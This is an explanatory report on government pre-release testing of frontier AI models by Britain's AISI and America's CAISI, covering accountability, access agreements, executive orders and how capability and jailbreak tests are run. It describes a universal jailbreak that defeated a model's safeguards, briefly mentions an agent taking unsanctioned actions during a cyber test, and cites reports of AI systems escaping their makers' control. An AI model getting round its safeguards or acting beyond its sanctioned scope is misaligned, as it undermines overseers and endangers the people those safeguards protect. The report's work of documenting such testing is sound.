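# Government testing of AI models before release, and who is accountable for their safety

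## Who tests unreleased AI models, and what accountability means

Before developers release their newest AI models, a government body may test what the models can do and how well their safeguards hold. Britain and the United States have both run such tests since 2024. The tests cover frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. They depend on pre-deployment access, which lets an outside tester use a model before its developer releases it to the public or to customers. People disagree about whether this testing makes developers more accountable for safety or lets them pass part of their job to the state.

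In late 2024, OpenAI gave a British government institute and an American one limited-time access to o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and the two tested it together, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the US measurement agency that houses the American institute. Under an agreement OpenAI had signed that August, the American institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the company, in consultation with the British one. OpenAI released o1 on December 5, and the British institute published the findings thirteen days later, on December 18. The decision to release the model was OpenAI's, and neither institute had the legal power to delay it.

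Testing after release needs no such permission. In July 2026, the same two institutes assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, after its release. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the release date as July 16. Such a test can warn governments and users, but the model is already available.

### The developer, private testers and governments

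A developer's own staff test a model first. They have it from the start of training, and only they can change it when they find something wrong. But outsiders have to take their results on trust. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British government said that developers' safety research followed no common standard of quality, and that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies, where nobody outside could verify them.

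Developers also hire private testers or give them access to their models. OpenAI named three, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, in its answers for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a survey of developers by a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI. It listed them alongside the American and British institutes and, without distinguishing government testers from private ones, described the whole group as "an additional layer of validation for key risks".

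The British government did draw that line in 2023, mainly because of secrecy. Tests that bear on national security require very sensitive knowledge, so in its view only governments can run them. A tester must know the right answer to judge whether a model's advice on a pathogen or a warhead is dangerous, and private companies generally have no access to that information. The American institute draws on a task force for this knowledge. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists specialists from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. OpenAI has credited the two governments with expertise in national security and in metrology, the science of measurement.

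Money is another reason. Christina Knight, a former senior policy adviser at the American institute, argued in Frazier, Knight and Patja's *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (2025) that many independent researchers lack the computing power for thorough safety work, which a government can pay for. A government also has no product to sell, which is why the British founding paper refers to evaluations "independent of commercial pressures".

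Only part of this work requires a government. The American institute's official remit is to lead *unclassified* evaluations, and a well-staffed private laboratory could in principle run many of those. The British institute has relied on private firms from the beginning. In its early work on misuse, the security company Trail of Bits helped assess whether language models made cyberattacks easier for novices, and Faculty AI helped test ways around the models' safeguards (AI Safety Institute, 2024). Contractors may therefore do part of a "government test", but the government still holds the classified knowledge and the standing to ask on the public's behalf.

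### AISI and CAISI

The British body is the AI Security Institute (AISI). Rishi Sunak's government launched it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, to succeed the Frontier AI Taskforce. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it is under a minister. It had two dozen researchers in February 2024 and more than 30 by May. It now claims over 100 technical staff, according to the website AI Directory.

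In early 2025, after a summit in Paris at which governments talked more about AI's opportunities than its dangers, the institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. Its work changed less than the new name suggests. Knight said a few months later that she had seen no shift in what the various institutes worked on. The AI Security Institute's list of publications supports this for Britain. The entries for spring 2026 include a great deal on cyberattacks, but also a paper on chatbots that flatter their users and a test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked.

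The American body has changed its name twice. The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after an executive order on AI, and set it up within NIST, part of the Commerce Department. Knight remembered that it started slowly, first with a director, then Paul Christiano, a researcher formerly at OpenAI, then herself and a few others. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the institute's first access agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024.

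In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but FedScoop, a federal technology news site, judged that the center's main role had hardly changed. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". That fall CAISI took its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

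CAISI's purpose has changed more than that of its British counterpart. It kept testing models, though many had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up the industry, and in May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, concentrates on what NIST calls demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also makes the center the industry's main point of contact in the government and assigns it to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The same office therefore tests American companies' models and defends those companies' interests abroad.

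Neither institute began with legal power to demand a model or stop a release. CAISI works through voluntary agreements. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI depends on developers' goodwill. That goodwill offered little protection that fall, when the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. In the United States, a text put before the House Science Committee (2026) would require the Commerce Secretary to establish a center of this kind in NIST. This would give the American tester a basis in statute, whereas until now it has rested on executive branch decisions.

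### Testing, approval and regulation

When AISI tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, its expert attackers found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that defeats a model's safeguards across many harmful requests. This one drew forbidden answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A test can produce a finding like this, but it cannot determine whether the finding is a reason to hold a model back.

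*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind study, describes evaluation as measuring a system and then judging the results against a standard such as "safe enough". It also argues that measurement is never neutral, because someone has chosen what to measure and how. AISI makes those choices in its own tests, but it does not designate any system as safe. It gives developers feedback without any warranty of accuracy and accepts no responsibility for their release decisions. The developer, which has a commercial interest in releasing the model, still judges whether it is safe enough.

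Under an approval system, an authority, rather than the company, decides whether a product may go on the market. It can refuse, as medicines agencies can with new drugs. Axios reported in May 2026 that the Trump administration was considering "pre-clearance" of new models, which would be approval in this sense if the government could refuse to clear a model.

Regulation is broader and applies to the company as well as the product. A regulator sets or enforces duties, possibly including a duty to test, and can penalize companies that neglect them. Knight said that of the roughly ten government AI institutes in the world in mid-2025, only the European Union's AI Office was a regulator. South Korea's institute was due to evaluate models under a new law but leave enforcement to others.

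AISI sets no pass mark, so when a developer accurately announces that the government tested its model, a customer may well conclude, wrongly, that the model passed. In 2024, AISI described its evaluations as preliminary and not comprehensive, and said it lacked the capacity to test every model that companies release. It chose which models to test by estimated risk, based on factors such as the computing power used in training and how widely people would be able to use the model.

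### What accountability means

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on whether the European Union has too little accountability, the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens defines the term as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament or a regulator, or something less formal, such as the press. This definition is narrower than everyday usage, in which "accountability" often means little more than responsible behavior.

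Under this definition, a company that behaves well out of conviction is responsible but not accountable, because nobody can question it. Publishing a safety report is not enough by itself either. But the definition doesn't require a law. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later scholarly work with the same three steps, allows the obligation to explain to be formal, moral or practical, and the consequences to be rewards as well as penalties. A voluntary testing agreement can therefore create some accountability. How much depends on who must explain, who can judge, and what follows from an unfavorable judgment.

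The arrangement that tested o1 provides weak accountability in some respects. The developer explains itself in the sense that it lets outsiders look for faults in its model, but it does so voluntarily and can withdraw. AISI is well equipped to judge the model but declines to give a verdict. A bad result does not in itself carry a legal penalty, although a developer may still fix the fault out of concern for its users or its reputation.

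The institutes may be more accurately described as suppliers of evidence to other forums, namely ministers, legislators, courts and the public. The value of that evidence would then depend on how much of it reaches those forums. AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent gaming of its tests, and it planned to publish only a selection of its results. On NIST's running list of CAISI's work, the model assessments from 2025 and 2026 cover publicly available Chinese systems such as DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2. The most recent evaluation of an American model on the list is the 2024 evaluation of o1.

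The testers should be accountable too. Britain promised "publicly accountable evaluations" in AISI's founding paper, and AISI answers to a minister who answers to Parliament. CAISI answers to the Commerce Secretary, though perhaps not only to him. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan under which three senior CAISI officials would answer to White House officials instead.

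### Two meanings of "outsourcing"

Some people think government testing strengthens accountability because a party with no stake in the product examines it. Others think it lets developers outsource a duty that should be theirs. Still others think testing should be legally required, whoever does it. Part of this disagreement comes from the word "outsource", which covers two different situations.

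Government tests can add to a developer's own tests or replace some of them. When they add, the company runs every test it would have run anyway and officials run more, which raises the chance of catching a fault. When they replace, the company drops a test, shrinks it or never builds it, because it expects officials to test for the same thing. The total amount of testing may then stay level or fall, and the people who can repair the model know less about it. Someone could consistently support the first kind of government testing and oppose the second.

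Government testing is meant to add to developers' own testing, not replace it. AISI has described itself as "a secondary check" and "a supplementary layer of oversight", and the founding paper leaves developers responsible for devising and conducting safety testing. OpenAI (2026) likewise describes independent testing as helping the company validate and further understand risks. These are statements of intent, and outsiders can't directly observe whether government testing replaces developers' testing in practice, because they would need to know what a developer would have tested if no government had offered.

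The official position also isn't quite consistent on tests that require secret knowledge. If only governments can run these tests, the government's check can't be secondary to the developer's, because the developer has no equivalent. The developer can hardly be blamed for not running a test it can't run. Yet AISI gives no warranty for its findings and takes no responsibility for the release. When such a test misses something, the developer can therefore say that it relied on the government, while the government can say that the developer made the decision.

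## The agreements and orders that give governments access

A developer's freedom to decide on a model's release depends partly on the terms under which it gave the government access, and few of those terms are public. From 2023 to the spring of 2026, governments got access through voluntary promises and agreements with companies. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that kept testing voluntary. Ten days later, his Commerce Department used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market.

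### The promises of 2023

On November 2, 2023, the last day of the Bletchley summit, Sunak announced that a group of governments and leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, had agreed to work together on testing new models before release. The agreement appeared in a chair's statement, which summarized a discussion and was not legally binding, so companies were free to ignore the testers' findings. The statement did not specify which versions of a model a company would supply, how long testers would have, what they had to keep secret or what they could publish.

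AISI then had to turn this into actual access, one company at a time. Its 2024 account of its approach mainly described what AISI itself would do, and did not specify how many days AISI would get with a model or whether a developer could veto a publication.

The Biden administration had also collected voluntary commitments from American developers, and NIST presented its first access agreements as building on them.

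### CAISI's agreements of 2024 and 2026

The August 2024 agreements, one with OpenAI and one with Anthropic, were memoranda of understanding. Such a memorandum records what the parties intend to do and usually creates no duty that a court would enforce. According to NIST, each one set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release, and for joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. NIST didn't define "major", so a company could presumably treat a smaller update as outside the agreement.

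NIST did not release the text of the memoranda when it announced them, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the companies had to supply versions of their models without safeguards, how long the testers would have, or whether NIST needed a company's consent to publish. The test of o1 shows only that the institutes could publish findings, at least after the model's release. NIST mentioned no duty on the companies to act on its suggestions. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the US Congressional Research Service, later pointed to two gaps in the agreements, which did not provide for public transparency about testing and did not include every frontier company.

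CAISI renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI under the Trump administration. NIST's May 5, 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, explains that the revised terms reflect directives from the Commerce Secretary and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy. *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*, a report from the federal technology news site MeriTalk, adds only that the changes reflect the administration's priorities. The public does not know how the terms changed, so Anthropic and OpenAI may now give the government more access than before, less access, or the same access for different purposes.

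The main news that day was the new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of companies NIST had named to five. NIST was somewhat more forthcoming about these than it had been in 2024:

- **Model versions.** Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that testers can measure what a model is able to do when it doesn't refuse. "Frequently" suggests that some don't, or don't always.
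- **Time.** NIST gave no minimum or usual period.
- **Confidentiality.** The agreements support testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. NIST did not explain what they may pass on, or to whom.
- **Publication.** NIST mentioned no right to publish and no duty to do so.
- **Findings.** The agreements support "voluntary product improvements". A developer can therefore receive a bad result and release the model unchanged.

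NIST also reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. NIST didn't say how many were done before release, and it didn't name the models, so outsiders can't tell how many were full evaluations of new American models and how many were checks on models already for sale.

These agreements are also weaker because CAISI has no basis in statute. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that more money might not give the center the authority to do its job.

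### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and reviewing models before release became a serious proposal in Washington. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", according to the online law journal Just Security. The White House scheduled a signing ceremony for an executive order in May, but Trump pulled the draft hours beforehand over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China. On June 2 he signed an order that allows the government up to 30 days with a model. The earlier draft would have given it 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

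Most of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the defense of government networks and critical infrastructure. Section 3 covers frontier models. It begins by giving the Treasury Secretary, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process that measures only the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would therefore stay outside the order, and only CAISI's voluntary agreements would cover it.

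The same officials had to set the level of cyber ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a particular model has reached that threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, among others. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes letting the NSA both set the threshold and decide which models meet it. The threshold is classified, and officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model is covered without learning exactly why.

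Developers take part voluntarily. While a model is under development, its developer can ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". These are organizations that the developer and the government choose together to use the model early, mainly to strengthen the cyber defenses of critical infrastructure. In the order, Trump also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such tools, which suggests who might benefit.

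Under the order, the 30 days run up to a model's release to trusted partners, which comes before its public release. The public could therefore wait well over 30 days after the government first receives a model. Many press accounts instead describe the 30 days as running up to public release. The order also makes 30 days a maximum and sets no minimum, so a company that offered three days would comply.

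Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models. Trump probably had little choice about this. Another article in Just Security argues that he could lawfully have imposed such a requirement only by relying on an existing statute, which he did not do, or by getting a new one from Congress. But the clause applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

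If testing produces a worrying result, the order doesn't require the developer to fix anything or the government to publish anything, and it creates no power to delay a release. It calls for "appropriate" protections for company secrets and against leaks by insiders, but leaves the details to a separate framework. The Congressional Research Service said the process could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short. It also warned companies that taking part could expose them to probing questions about their training data and their own safety tests, and that federal systems holding those details would attract hackers.

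The order does not name CAISI, which already had agreements with five developers. The lead agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, but the Secretary has no other role.

### The unpublished framework

The framework was supposed to fill in the missing terms. On August 3, a White House official announced that it had been complete by its August 1 deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, the administration briefed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

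Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), citing three people familiar with the discussions, reported that only companies in the process would receive the framework's details. In the order, Trump classified the benchmark but not the framework, and he didn't require anyone to publish the framework. An official told Axios that the government had no need to "broadcast" something merely because it was unclassified.

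A few details came out anyway. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that the tests measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. Semafor, in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, expected the document to mirror evaluations already under way. According to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, the plan leaves out some open models, which anyone can download and run. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that developers of open models were also largely absent from the preview, and objected that the secrecy favors incumbents. Large companies can plan a release around rules they have read, while a smaller competitor has to decide whether to join a process it has never seen.

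Critics with differing politics objected to the framework's secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling", and Stan reported that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the framework published. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that outsiders would not learn the criteria, which companies were covered or who the trusted partners were.

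The case for keeping the benchmark secret is reasonable, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them and stay under the threshold. The case for keeping the procedural rules secret is much weaker, because it's hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing how long the NSA may keep a model or whether a company may appeal.

The White House had still not released the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) listed questions that outsiders could not yet answer in *The Many Open Questions*. One was whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. This mattered to Britain after the White House asked that September for new models to be withheld from AISI.

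Test results also became less public over the same months. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June Wall Street Journal report that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out the order. The pause can't have been total at first, because CAISI and AISI published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 after its release in mid-July. But in August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In November the Associated Press still described the center as no longer publishing its research, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

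### How voluntary the system is in practice

The administration's most forceful intervention came before the framework existed. On Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the public version of the same model. The public lost all access to Fable 5, although the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using it. Forlini reported that officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen both models' security before they became available again.

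No government test seems to have prompted this decision. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cautiously attributes it to a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, and calls the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon raised its concerns with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. The classified benchmark was not due for another seven weeks.

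The legal basis was shaky too. American export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even when no goods cross a border. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that this rule is a strained fit for a chatbot. A foreign user has at most potential access to answers the model hasn't yet written, and the Commerce Department's export office has said that potential access is not a release. The department could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items instead, but the category that would have covered a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) was part of a Biden-era rule that the same office rescinded in May 2025. If a court would have agreed with the essay, the measure worked largely because Anthropic complied.

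Two weeks later, on June 26, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners instead of launching it openly. The company said it had done this at the government's request and had told the government who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch. The administration gave what Axios called a "green light" on July 8, and OpenAI released the model broadly the next day, 13 days after the preview.

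By mid-July, officials were also deciding who could use new models before the public. Until then, Anthropic had chosen the early users of Mythos through its own program, Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar program called Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report, based on two unnamed people, that the government now had to approve both companies' lists of early users. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

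The harshest reading of these events is Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress. Conner also wrote the October list of open questions. In his view, the export controls were an implicit threat to every other developer, which makes the program "voluntary" in name only. He concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects mostly to the lack of public standards and court review, which would let a president secretly favor one company over another.

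A licensing system requires approval before release and imposes some penalty for releasing without it. The release of GPT-5.6 clearly involved the first of these. OpenAI waited for permission, and its public statements confirm that it held the model back because officials had asked it to.

The evidence for a penalty is weaker. Conner writes that the administration is punishing companies that don't comply with its requests, but Anthropic had been in a testing agreement since 2024, and none of these accounts describes it refusing a test. Anthropic was also fighting the Defense Department in court over a separate matter, so its treatment may reflect that dispute as much as any policy on AI models. Whatever the motive, OpenAI had just seen officials take a competitor's product off the market without a published standard, and refusing a polite request two weeks later would have been a considerable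 risk.

Developers also have their own reasons to cooperate. Three days after the order, Trump directed national security agencies to work with industry to give their staff access to the most advanced models, according to the Congressional Research Service, and a company that wants the resulting contracts has good reason to be helpful. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, ABC News reported, which suggests that it does not feel coerced into testing. A developer can welcome the tests and still resent losing control of its launch date.

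The word "voluntary" fits some parts of the system better than others. Developers still seem free to decide whether to let CAISI test a model and whether to act on its findings. In the summer of 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic, at least, seemed much less free to choose their release dates and early users. Developers in the United States can now face the consequences that Bovens's definition of accountability requires. But in the one case where officials took a model off the market, they were apparently reacting to a competitor's complaint, and developers have no published guidance on how to avoid the same treatment.

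Trump returned to persuasion in September. After reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, he asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by November the administration had not said how it would monitor them, ABC News reported. None of these arrangements imposes a statutory duty like those in the European Union and some American states.

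| Arrangement | Legal basis | What is tested | Who sees the results | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley promises and AISI access, from 2023 | None; depends on developers' goodwill | Capabilities and safeguards | AISI and the developer; the public sees a selection | The developer |
| US agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | Voluntary memoranda; NIST announced them without the text | Capabilities and safety risks of "major new models" | The institute and the developer; the public saw the o1 findings | The developer |
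| Renegotiated and new CAISI agreements, May 2026 | Voluntary agreements; NIST announced them without the text | Abilities that bear on national security, often with safeguards reduced or removed | CAISI, the developer and other agencies; no public results for American models | The developer |
| Executive Order 14409 and its framework, June and August 2026 | Executive order; joining is voluntary; framework unpublished as of October 13 | Cyber abilities, against a classified benchmark | The NSA and other agencies; developers and researchers "as appropriate" | The developer; the order creates no power to refuse |
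| Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | Export regulations, on a disputed reading | No formal test; apparently a jailbreak report from Amazon | No published findings | The Commerce Department, which acted after release |
| White House requests on GPT-5.6 and early users, summer 2026 | No public legal basis | Officials previewed GPT-5.6's capabilities | The White House and the developer | Formally the developer; in practice OpenAI waited for the White House |

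## How capability tests and jailbreak tests are run

Government testers run two kinds of test on a model. A capability test measures what the model can do at its best, usually with some safeguards switched off. A safeguard test, often called a jailbreak test, measures whether a determined user can make the protected model give help it should refuse. Testers need both results to judge the risk. Getting past the safeguards hardly matters if the model can't provide useful information about pathogens, but a model that can provide a great deal may be safe to sell only while its safeguards hold.

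### The steps of a capability test

The joint test of o1 in late 2024 is a good example, because US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a detailed technical report on it. The two institutes first chose which threats to test for, settling on hacking, biology, and software and AI development. Software development can pose a threat because a model that can't hack might still help someone build one that can.

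Testers often receive a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, instead of the finished product. For capability tests, the best choice is a helpful-only model, which the developer has not trained to refuse, because refusals would lower the score. The institutes' version of o1 lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release. It also had trouble using software tools and formatting its output, and the testers had to work around both problems.

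The testers then gave o1 tools and a budget, and connected it to a scaffold, a program that lets a model act as an agent. The scaffold sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model replies with a command, and the scaffold runs it on a virtual computer and includes the result in the next message. This repeats until the model finishes or uses up its budget, which was 100 messages in the American hacking tests. The tools included a command line, a Python interpreter and a program for taking compiled software apart. Testers try to keep the tests isolated from real systems, though in July 2026 an agent took unsanctioned actions during one of the AI Security Institute's routine cyber tests.

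Before recording any scores, the institutes ran o1 on a separate set of practice tasks, reviewed what had gone wrong, and changed their prompts and environments. Then they ran the whole test, made more fixes, and ran it again. This work is called elicitation, and without it testers can easily mistake their own unclear instructions for a lack of ability in the model.

A model's answers are partly random, so each task needs several attempts. The American institute gave every model ten attempts at each of 40 hacking tasks and reported two measures. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt. Pass@10 is the share of tasks solved at least once in ten attempts. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it will solve the task at least once in ten with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. A task that it solves 10% of the time therefore has a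 65% chance of counting as solved under Pass@10. This measure is reasonable for hacking, because an attacker can see whether a break-in has worked and try again if it hasn't. It would be less reasonable for laboratory work, where every failure uses up time and materials.

Most hacking tasks are easy to score. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string of text, and a computer can check whether the string is correct. Specialists from the NSA and CISA also read records of o1's attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were. Biology tasks are harder to score. For UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of the institute's tests, models wrote laboratory protocols and AI graders scored them from 1 to 10 for feasibility. The institute then tested some of the protocols in a laboratory to check the grades.

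Finally, testers need something to compare the score with. People with PhDs scored 38% on AISI's biology questions, so a model that scores 45% has done better than the experts. For hacking tasks, the American institute's human baseline was the time the first team took to solve each one in a competition, which ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours. The institutes also compared o1 with four models already on the market, including two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a new model can do no more than existing ones, releasing it probably adds little danger.

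### What the institutes found in o1

| Test | Institute | o1 | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | American | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, "technical non-expert" level | British | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, "cybersecurity apprentice" level | British | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (100% = best human result) | American | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | British | 50% | 67% |
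| General reasoning | British | 57% | 58% |

The hacking scores are Pass@10, the share of tasks a model solved at least once in ten attempts. One passage of the technical report gives o1's apprentice-level score as 46%, but the detailed results and NIST's summary both give 36%.

o1 scored higher on hacking than its best competitor in the American test and lower in the British one, but both gaps are small given the number of tasks. The standard error for o1's 45% in the American institute's test was √(0.45 × 0.55 / 39), or about 8 percentage points. That gives a 95% range of roughly 29% to 61%, which easily includes the best competitor's 35%. Comparing the models task by task is somewhat more informative. o1 solved 18 of the 40 tasks, including all 14 that the best competitor solved. If the two models were equally good, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that the same model solved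 all four tasks on which they differed. The British institute had only 13 apprentice-level tasks, so its ten-point gap amounts to little more than one task.

NIST concluded that o1 was largely on par with the other models, except that it was somewhat better at cryptography. That exception is based on three tasks that only o1 solved. It solved one in all ten attempts, another in three attempts and the last in one.

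In biology, the results depended heavily on how the American institute ran its tests. On 33 questions about cloning DNA, o1 scored below human experts when the testers counted single answers, but matched them when they asked each question 20 times and took the most common answer. Access to software tools raised its scores on DNA and protein sequences. When the testers removed the multiple-choice options from some questions, its scores mostly fell, partly because it gave answers that were off by one. AISI also tested biology but did not publish its findings.

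The institutes acknowledged that they had used one basic type of agent and spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so o1 might have done better with more effort. Their error bars did not cover the effect of a different agent design. AISI had only two hacking tasks at expert level and none at the level of a state's hackers, and it said it could not assess the ceiling of o1's abilities. Customers knew neither the results nor these limits when the model came out. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the safety report published that day, mentioned that the two governments had tested a version of o1 but did not include their results.

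### Claude Mythos Preview and the statistics of ten attempts

By spring 2026, models had improved so much that UK AISI was running out of hard tasks. According to its April paper, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

These tasks test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack involves many steps across several computers. AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed to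 complete another range, "Cooling Tower", which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. But it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of that range, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it can attack industrial equipment.

Both ranges are easier than most real targets because they have no active defenders and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

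In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts are enough to establish that a model can do something, but they give only a rough idea of how often. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For an observed success rate p̂ in n attempts, it runs between the two values of

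(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Six successes in ten give an interval of about 31% to 83%, and three in ten give about 11% to 60%. The newer checkpoint might therefore complete "The Last Ones" in a third of attempts or in four-fifths of them.

The intervals also overlap a lot, so the rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement on its own. Under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, two equally good versions would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time. Two other results strengthen the case for a real improvement: the newer version completed a range that no model had completed before, and it did better on other benchmarks. The intervals apply only to repeated attacks on the same simulated network, and other networks could be much easier or harder.

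AISI's other measure had the opposite problem, because the newest models hardly ever failed. The institute estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes at 80% reliability. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November estimate of eight months. Then Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, which would take a human eight hours or more, on every attempt, even with a deliberately low cap of 2.5 million tokens (the small units of text that models read and write). Without the cap, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. It can still tell that these models are better than their predecessors, but it can't measure how much better they are.

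### The steps of a safeguard test

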